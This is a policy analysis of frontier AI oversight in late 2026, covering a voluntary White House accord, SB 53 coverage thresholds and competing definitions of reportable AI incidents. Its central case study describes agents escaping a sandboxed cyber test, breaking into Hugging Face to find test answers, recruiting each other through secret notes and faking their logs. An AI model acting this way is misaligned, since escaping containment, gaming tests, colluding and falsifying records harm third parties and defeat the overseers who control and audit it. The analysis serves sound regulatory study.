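The Trump administration has asked for outside scrutiny too, again without a law. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

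1. Technical controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and is responsible for making sure that the company acts on them.

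*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Trump has called it "morally binding". The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together in regular meetings.

The accord also originally contained no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House says only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House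 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check than the commitments of 2023. By New Year anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and whom it chose. It will be much harder to find out whether the minimum standards are any good, because each company sets its own and, under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board. A company could therefore meet every deadline without the public learning of any incidents.

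The task force's language is tougher than its powers. After Anthropic's October report, officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification. Yet they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting that same week, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that wants government contracts or goodwill may well comply anyway, but the accord provides no penalty for one that doesn't.

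### Two older industry schemes

Two American industries set up voluntary safety schemes after disasters, with very different results. The US chemical industry's association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, process safety and emergency response. In the early years the association neither required independent inspections nor expelled members that fell short.

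In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that US factories must report by law to compare the scheme's members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that poor performers could benefit from the scheme's good name while doing nothing, because nobody punished them for it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a similar result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimating that members' plants produced 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the scheme.

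In a companion study, however, the same two economists found that members' plants had fewer accidents, probably because an explosion wrecks the owner's plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Companies seem to have used the scheme's advice where it saved them money, which fits the public-good argument. Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because a separate law made factories report their emissions. AI has no comparable public record of incidents against which to check a pledge.

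The nuclear scheme was much stronger. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every US nuclear plant operator joined. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The chief executives learn each other's grades at an annual meeting, so a bad grade embarrasses them in front of peers whose opinion they value. INPO also collects and analyses reports of unusual events at the plants and sends the lessons to the other operators.

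Operators had financial reasons to heed INPO, as well as the fear of embarrassment. Their mutual insurer made INPO membership a condition of cover and took the grades into account in its premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also shut a plant down, and that power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board, and the company's top executives left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of the institute, Rees argues that INPO's influence depended heavily on the regulator in the background.

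The nuclear industry's record improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. It is uncertain how much INPO contributed to this, because all the operators joined at once, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same period.

Embedded evaluators and the accord's auditors now give AI companies a partial version of the first ingredient, inspection. But these inspectors are not peers, and the accord doesn't require them to grade companies on a common scale, so chief executives don't have to hear that a rival did better. The accord is not linked to insurance, and no federal agency has statutory power over AI models comparable to the Commission's power to close a plant.

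Copying the institute would also be harder in AI. American electricity companies mostly served separate territories and could pass many safety costs on to their customers, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an engineer from a rival company who inspected a laboratory would see valuable secrets. INPO also keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which helped operators be frank with each other. But people living near a plant had to rely on the Commission to tell them whether it was safe.

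## Which companies the duties cover

Unlike a pledge, which binds the companies that sign it, a law has to define which companies it covers. The main AI safety laws and proposals define them by how much computing went into a model and how much money the company earns or spends. These thresholds may still change. Singer and colleagues list the choice of companies among the design decisions California faces as it implements SB 53.

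### What the thresholds measure

| Rule | Training compute | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ operations | None |
| The same three states: large frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| EU AI Act: models presumed to pose systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ operations | None |
| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million a year from AI, or over $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |

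Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is a rough measure of ability, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can estimate it before training starts. Training with more compute also generally costs more, and a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 describes the companies above 10²⁶ operations as spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models.

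A company can stay below a compute threshold by training more efficiently, partly by learning from other companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models and adopt efficiency improvements that American companies have already proven. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. A compute threshold may therefore cover the leading company's model but miss an equally capable one trained later with less compute.

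Revenue approximates a company's ability to pay for compliance but is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the world's most capable model without becoming a large frontier developer. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that California counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Including affiliates stops a company from avoiding the threshold by moving its sales into a sister company. But because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2025 to $3 billion in 2026 stays in the lower tier until January 2027.

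California's lawmakers originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. They raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The change makes no difference to the biggest developers. Anthropic (2026) said in May that its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, 94 times the higher threshold.

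Anthropic (2026) proposed the research-spending test in its *Advanced AI Framework* to cover laboratories that sell nothing, alongside a revenue test that counts only income from AI. Under California's law, a supermarket chain that trained one very large model would be a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales. It would have duties under Anthropic's proposal only if its AI revenue or AI research spending were also large. However, research spending is easier to disguise than total revenue because a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and computing bills count as research.

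### One model over the line

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained even one model above the compute threshold, or started a training run meant to cross it. It must then report critical safety incidents, but only those "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. Reporting incidents that involve its other foundation models, meaning general-purpose models below the threshold, is optional.

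Suppose a company has trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a smaller one with 6 × 10²⁵. If the company loses control of the larger model and the model injures someone, the company has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. It does not have to report the same incident to the office if the smaller model caused it. A rival that has trained only a model of the smaller size is not a frontier developer.

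This gap was deliberate. An earlier version covered foundation models below the compute threshold, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal from the bill among the concessions to opponents.

A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue, because only those with enough revenue to count as large must publish frameworks and send risk summaries to the state. The civil penalty that Kodama and Chen quote from the statute also applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but do not face that fine if they fail to.

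Later training can move a model over the compute threshold. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, notes that California's count of training operations includes fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model.

The threshold applies to the operations used for each model, though, not to the company's total. A developer could train a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and make two products from it, using another 1.5 × 10²⁵ on each. Each product would come to 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, although the company would have used 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total.

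The committee's analysis defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing on the model. A startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore does not appear to count as a frontier developer. This exempts many small businesses from the duties, but if the startup's changes cause an accident, the startup does not have to report it and the original developer may never learn of it.

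### The compute line in practice

On 26 January 2026, less than four weeks after SB 53 took effect, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. Other companies may well have passed the training compute threshold without the public knowing, because developers usually keep their training compute secret from competitors.

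Anthropic gave up some of that secrecy on 4 December, when its chief science officer published the company's record of how well its models predict text (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post the same day that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI ability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

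"Most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. It would then have to publish a framework and follow it, but California could not require it to report incidents involving most of the Claude models it released this year. Outsiders can't tell which of Anthropic's published incidents involved a model above the threshold. If Anthropic had kept every model just below it, the company would have no duties under the three state laws, whatever its revenue.

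McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Only OpenAI could confirm this claim because Anthropic, as McCandlish acknowledged, does not know other developers' training figures.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate in two ways as the technology improves. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a dangerous ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after, so the law will miss models that it would once have covered. Computing also gets cheaper, so ordinary companies will eventually be able to afford 10²⁶ operations for models no longer considered advanced. The law will then cover companies that legislators never had in mind.

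Anthropic proposes to address the first problem by lowering the threshold. McCandlish said the company called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects because of the second problem. He argues that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also said 10²⁵ FLOPs is about one-hundredth of the level of leading models, and that the costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage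 over smaller ones.

The objection is strong against a low compute threshold alone, but much weaker against Anthropic's published framework, which covers only companies that also have $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Few startups reach either amount. Some leading models are also much closer to 10²⁵ than Sacks's comparison implies, according to Anthropic's figures.

### Other ways to draw the line

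A capability test would cover any model that can do specified dangerous things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Such a test is closest to what lawmakers care about, and Anthropic's framework suggests that it may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train. But a company would learn whether the law covered it only after training and testing the model. Developers would also again have an incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities, because they would normally run the tests themselves.

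Substitutes for a real capability test can also mislead. OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but scored lower on an index of general ability, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

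Lawmakers could instead set a threshold for the company as a whole and cover all the models of any company that meets it. New York's legislature first passed a bill that defined large developers as those spending more than $100 million a year on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Accountants can check that figure, and a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting its work among many small training runs. It might still try to avoid it by having a partner pay for the computing.

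California could get much of the same benefit by keeping its present tests and extending the reporting duty to every foundation model that a frontier developer makes. This would add little work, since a harmless model rarely causes an event serious enough to report. The company would no longer have to work out a model's exact training compute before deciding whether to report an injury. The change would not cover a company whose models are all below the compute threshold.

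Regulators could also decide case by case which companies the duties cover. In the EU, a company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and deployed it there owes the safety duties unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate models below that threshold. Companies would find it hard to evade designation by adjusting how they count operations, but they cannbe sure in advance where they stand, and an official could use the power to favour one company over another. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power.

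By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which companies are covered, but only the Legislature can change them. Anthropic proposes that a federal agency review the criteria at least once a year, with legal safeguards against excessive discretion. Annual changes would make it harder for companies to stay just below a threshold for long, but would also complicate planning for training runs that take months, so companies would need notice before a revised rule took effect.

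None of these tests works well if the authorities don't know which companies meet them. New York will require each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts before it operates a frontier model in the state. SB 53 has no such requirement. Even New York will depend on companies to report correctly that they qualify, because the state cannot see their training compute.

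### Companies that don't train frontier models

The state laws leave out businesses that only deploy models, such as hospitals and banks. Making every deployer monitor for rare catastrophic events would be expensive and produce many useless reports. A narrower duty would require deployers only to tell the developer or the state about any serious incident they discover, which would cost them nothing until something went wrong.

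The case for covering outside evaluators is stronger, because their job is to find dangers. Anthropic's draft bill would require registered evaluators to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic's June framework would also require evaluators with privileged access to protect the models against misuse and theft. California's November recommendations would require licensed evaluators to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

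Such a duty could help evaluators as well as burden them. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An evaluator that must report by law can tell its client that it had no choice. But it also needs protection from retaliation by the client, and LawAI points out that SB 53 gives evaluation providers none.

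Cloud providers know how much computing their customers rent. If they had to report very large training runs, a state could check some developers' claims to be below the threshold. The check would be incomplete, because some of the largest developers own their data centres and others could divide their work among several providers. The reports would also give the state confidential information about many customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

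California's SB 53 has no general exemption for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment. In practice, these developers have a lighter reporting duty, because the 15-day deadline starts only when they discover an incident, and they cannot see what happens on other people's machines. SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish a way to contact them, so users can send them warnings.

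### Universities and other exemptions

New York exempts universities engaged in research, while SB 53 has no equivalent provision. The exemption currently makes little difference, since few universities could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model, and LawAI found no universities among the publicly known frontier developers.

The exemption would matter more if a university trained a frontier model. Many large universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, so a test based on total revenue would put them in the same tier as OpenAI. The exemption spares academic researchers that tier's obligations. But a model that escapes from a university's computers can do as much damage as one that escapes from a company's. Lawmakers could exempt universities from paying fees and publishing long documents but still require them to report incidents.

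Location can also exempt a model. New York's act applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this limit may help the act survive a claim that it interferes with interstate commerce, a challenge to which SB 53 may be more vulnerable.

The EU's main exemption is in the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Developers could rely on this exemption if an unreleased model breaks out of a test, but it would protect them much less if the model were already on sale. California does not make this distinction, so a frontier model can trigger the duty before any customer has access to it.

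## Which events must be reported

California's law requires covered developers to report an event to the state only if it meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena note, so developers must report the same events in all three states. Californian officials concluded that the definition did not cover the best-known AI accident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

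### Harm in the state definition

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four categories of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results (harm required).
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (harm required).
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury (harm required).
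4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk (no harm required). Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

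If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe. An escaped model that stole $900 million without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer would also fall outside all four categories.

Lawmakers narrowed the definition by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this change among the concessions to opponents. Several trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it.

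### The European and federal definitions

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

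The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report. Its examples are cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, including by the model itself.

US federal guidance focuses on what the AI did rather than the damage that followed. On 16 October 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. A near miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Examples of control incidents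 include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

| | Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | Serious incident (EU) | Control incident and near miss (US federal guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Required in three of the four categories | Required by the Act; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Not required |
| Near misses | Only deception that fits the fourth category | Not included | Included, under a separate definition |
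| Internal testing | Included, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | Disputed for unreleased models | Included; the guidance is mainly about training and testing |
| Theft of a model's weights | Only if injury or catastrophic harm follows | Included under the Code | Only if an agent copies the weights without instruction |
| Misuse by outsiders | Only if injury or catastrophic harm fits a category | Included if one of the listed harms follows | Not included |

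### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could attack software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, to contain the agents.

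According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server that handled software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then combined other flaws with stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's infrastructure, where they looked for the answers to the test, all without being told to.

METR found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board where agents left each other secret notes, and that about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

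The facts came out in stages:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had detected a breach, and said that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and that they had escaped from an internal test.
- **31 July:** EU officials said that OpenAI had informed them before it went public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*.
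- **10 August:** A Californian official told a legislative hearing that the breach had not met the state's reporting threshold.
- **18 August:** OpenAI said that it had strengthened containment, widened monitoring and slowed some training.
- **Late August:** METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the findings of a limited investigation that OpenAI had allowed.
- **16 November:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI.

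Bonta's suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It therefore doesn't depend on the reporting duty. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

### The breach under each definition

California's first three categories are easy to rule out, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Whether the incident had to be reported therefore depends on the fourth category, which Arnold and Llerena analyzed element by element for the Institute for Law and AI in July.

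To satisfy this element, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They had certainly got around its controls, but Arnold and Llerena could not tell from the public record whether the agents had tried to hide it. An agent that uses every available means to solve a task may break a rule without deceiving anyone. METR's later finding about the faked logs makes this element much easier to satisfy.

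The deception also had to happen outside a test designed to elicit it. This element is arguably met too. The agents were being tested at the time, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

The last element, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach was too remote from mass injury or enormous property damage, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions. One could argue the opposite, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The breach lacked scale, but the fourth category requires only evidence of increased risk, not 50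 casualties. The statute does not specify how much the risk must rise.

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the 10 August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR had not yet published its findings about the logs. In September a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

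State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. It might have, since its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

The EU result is also debatable. The breach killed nobody, and a temporary intrusion into a software platform is hardly an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Harm to property might have been serious enough, and the fundamental-rights category could apply if the agents had exposed personal data. The Code fits much better because it expressly lists cyberattacks. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not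 be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required a report at all.

Part of the uncertainty concerns testing. The Act's exemption for research models might cover OpenAI's prototype but is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers still disagree about how far the Act covers such incidents.

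OpenAI notified the EU authorities anyway. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that by mid-September the company had sent no formal report about RubyGems or about the German wiki that its agents took over. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly. The Act allows that reading because it doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be.

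The breach easily fits the federal definition of a control incident. Several agents acted together, their actions were significant, OpenAI had not instructed them to attack anyone, and they defeated the sandbox that set the limits of their task. OpenAI could have established this without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. But the federal guidance appeared three months after the breach and is voluntary.

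### Actions caused by an attacker

The federal definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take. Control incidents under the guidance therefore exclude prompt injection, in which an agent obeys a command that an attacker has hidden in, for example, a web page. They also exclude misbehavior caused by a hidden trigger that someone deliberately built into the agent's model.

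The exclusion separates failures with different causes. When an attacker misleads an agent, the remedy is to filter what the agent reads, limit what it can do and find the attacker. When an agent breaks a rule unprompted, the developer also has to examine how it trained the model. Hoefer points out that the two kinds of failure can produce similar headlines, even though nobody told the agent to misbehave in the second case. Cybersecurity practice already covers many attacks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part of its updated guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

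The distinction is much less useful to a victim. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that it overlooks organisations that agents may harm. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital needs a warning whether or not an attacker planted the command. The developer may also take weeks to find the planted command or conclude that there wasn't one. A reporting law that used the federal definition would therefore work better if it required the report first and let investigators classify the cause later.

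The definition is hard to apply to the message board in the Hugging Face breach. Suppose one agent works out how to enter Hugging Face and posts the method with an invitation to join in, and a second agent follows it. The first agent plainly acted without instructions, but the second had instructions from a source acting against OpenAI's interests. If that source counts as adversarial, the definition would cover the agent that started the attack but not the hundreds that joined it.

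That result would be perverse, because agents recruiting each other is one of the more worrying parts of the breach. It is better to read "adversarial source" as an outside attacker and to treat the operator's own agents as a single group. The definition's reference to "one or more" agents supports this reading. A legal version could state that a message from another of the company's agents is not an instruction unless someone outside the group planted it.

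### Conditions that only an investigation can settle

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the state definition is that it makes reporting depend on questions that a report should help answer. Governments require incident reports because they don't yet know what happened or how worrying it is, but under the fourth category, the duty to report depends on whether a model deceived its developer and whether catastrophic risk rose.

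In the case of the faked logs, if California's 15-day reporting period had started by 21 July, when OpenAI made its public statement, it would have ended by 5 August, weeks before METR's findings came out. OpenAI held the logs and may have known about the deception much earlier, but outsiders could not check. A company that investigates slowly could say in good faith that it has not yet discovered a reportable incident.

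Arnold and Llerena would keep loss of control and deception as grounds for reporting, but an event could be reportable without either. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if it did no harm. They would also include information that is unexpected, indicates advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or demonstrates a failure of safety or security.

The argument is persuasive about the fourth category, but the proposed replacements have some of the same weakness. Engineers can disagree about what is "unexpected", and a company that expected its agents to cheat could argue that an escape was no surprise. A security failure is easier to recognise. The most workable triggers are facts that a company can establish in the first few days, such as whether an agent reached a network the operator had closed to it, used credentials nobody had given it, or changed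 its own logs.

OpenAI has suggested similar wording. On 22 August it asked California to require companies to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal was about monitoring, but the same wording could also define which events must be reported. It would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring any finding about deception. It would not cover the false police tip and the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed, since neither involved stealing confidential information, or an escape that stayed inside the developer's own systems.

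### Near misses and unreleased models

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that laws also require reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

Near misses may reveal a weakness in time to fix it. Hoefer explains that an accident shows what failed once, while near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, and its agents began using the German wiki on 11 May, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI had reported those early signs, other companies might have had weeks to check their own agents before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if the authority had understood the report and passed the warning on.

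It is hard to decide how close to harm an event must come to count as a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition of a near miss is broad and covers any event that could have resulted in harm but did not. Under that definition, an agent's attempt to open a forbidden connection might count even if a firewall blocked it as intended.

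A reporting rule could narrow the category according to which safeguards were left. If an agent gets through the sandbox and only a second barrier stops it, the company has learned that its first barrier doesn't work. If only luck or an outsider who happened to notice prevented harm, the event is nearly as informative as an accident. An attempt blocked at the first barrier is ordinary by comparison, unless the agent used a new method. Such a rule would require little speculation about what harm might have followed, but companies would have to record in advance which safeguards they rely on.

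GovAI's second extension would change European law more than Californian law. SB 53 already covers unreleased models, although its harm requirements exclude most internal incidents. In the EU, the research exemption is part of the reason for doubt about whether unreleased models are covered, so removing that doubt could make a large difference.

Arnold and Llerena give a practical reason for covering events that occur before a model's commercial release. A developer is usually the first user of its most capable models, and may run them with fewer safeguards to measure what they can do. The Hugging Face breach happened under those conditions. If a law required reports only after commercial release, the authorities would get their information after the period in which the developer knew least about the model. There is still good reason to exempt behaviour that a test deliberately provokes and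 successfully contains, because otherwise developers would have to file an incident report for every successful safety test.

### The case for a narrow trigger

A narrow definition is easier to enforce. Outsiders can see deaths, injuries and huge losses, so the authorities have some chance of noticing when a company fails to report one, but little chance of noticing an unreported near miss on a private server. However, the same visibility makes the reports less valuable. Arnold and Llerena observe that a law limited to mass harm gives governments little information that they and the public don't already have.

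Narrow triggers also limit the number of reports. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint described in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Even if all 80 happened in one year, an agency would have fewer than two reports a week to read, which is manageable. Volume is a much bigger problem for near misses. Suppose five developers each run a million agent tasks a week, and one task in 10,000 produces a blocked attempt to break a rule. The state would get 500 reports a week, or 26,000 a year. At two hours per report, reading them would take about 30 full-time employees, who could easily miss the few that mattered.

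The number of reports also depends on what counts as one incident. In the German wiki case, researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, which could be one report or thousands. Grouping events with the same cause is the sensible approach, but a company might then put a break-in and trivial rule-breaking in the same report and describe both as minor.

Vague terms are a serious problem when a mistake can lead to a penalty. Reasonable engineers may disagree about whether an agent's action was "significant" or whether its operator had lost control. Cautious companies will report everything that might qualify, while others will choose the narrowest reading their lawyers can defend. The fourth category is narrow but has the same problem, and this is a reason to prefer clear definitions, such as "bodily injury" or "reached the internet from a closed environment", over ones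 that are merely narrow.

The work a report takes depends on what it contains. California's form requires so little that the work of completing it is a weak reason for the state's high reporting threshold. A full reconstruction is a greater burden because the engineers who would write it are often the ones needed to contain the incident.

Finally, reports are of little use to an authority that can't interpret them. California sends them to an emergency-management agency, where a reader would need to understand sandboxes and model training well to tell a routine failure from a new one. Arnold and Llerena, who want more reporting, concede that society bears the burden of reporting without most of the benefit if reports stay in an agency with limited authority. Less serious events could go through a separate channel. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for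 Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the formal notification of a qualifying incident from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. On this view, the law needs to compel only the formal notification. But companies decide what to share through the continuous exchange, and OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident until Reuters reported it.

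### Short reports for many events

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a light report for a wide range of events and more onerous disclosure only for the narrower categories in today's laws. California currently sets a very high threshold for reporting and requires only a very short report, so it gets few reports and learns little from each.

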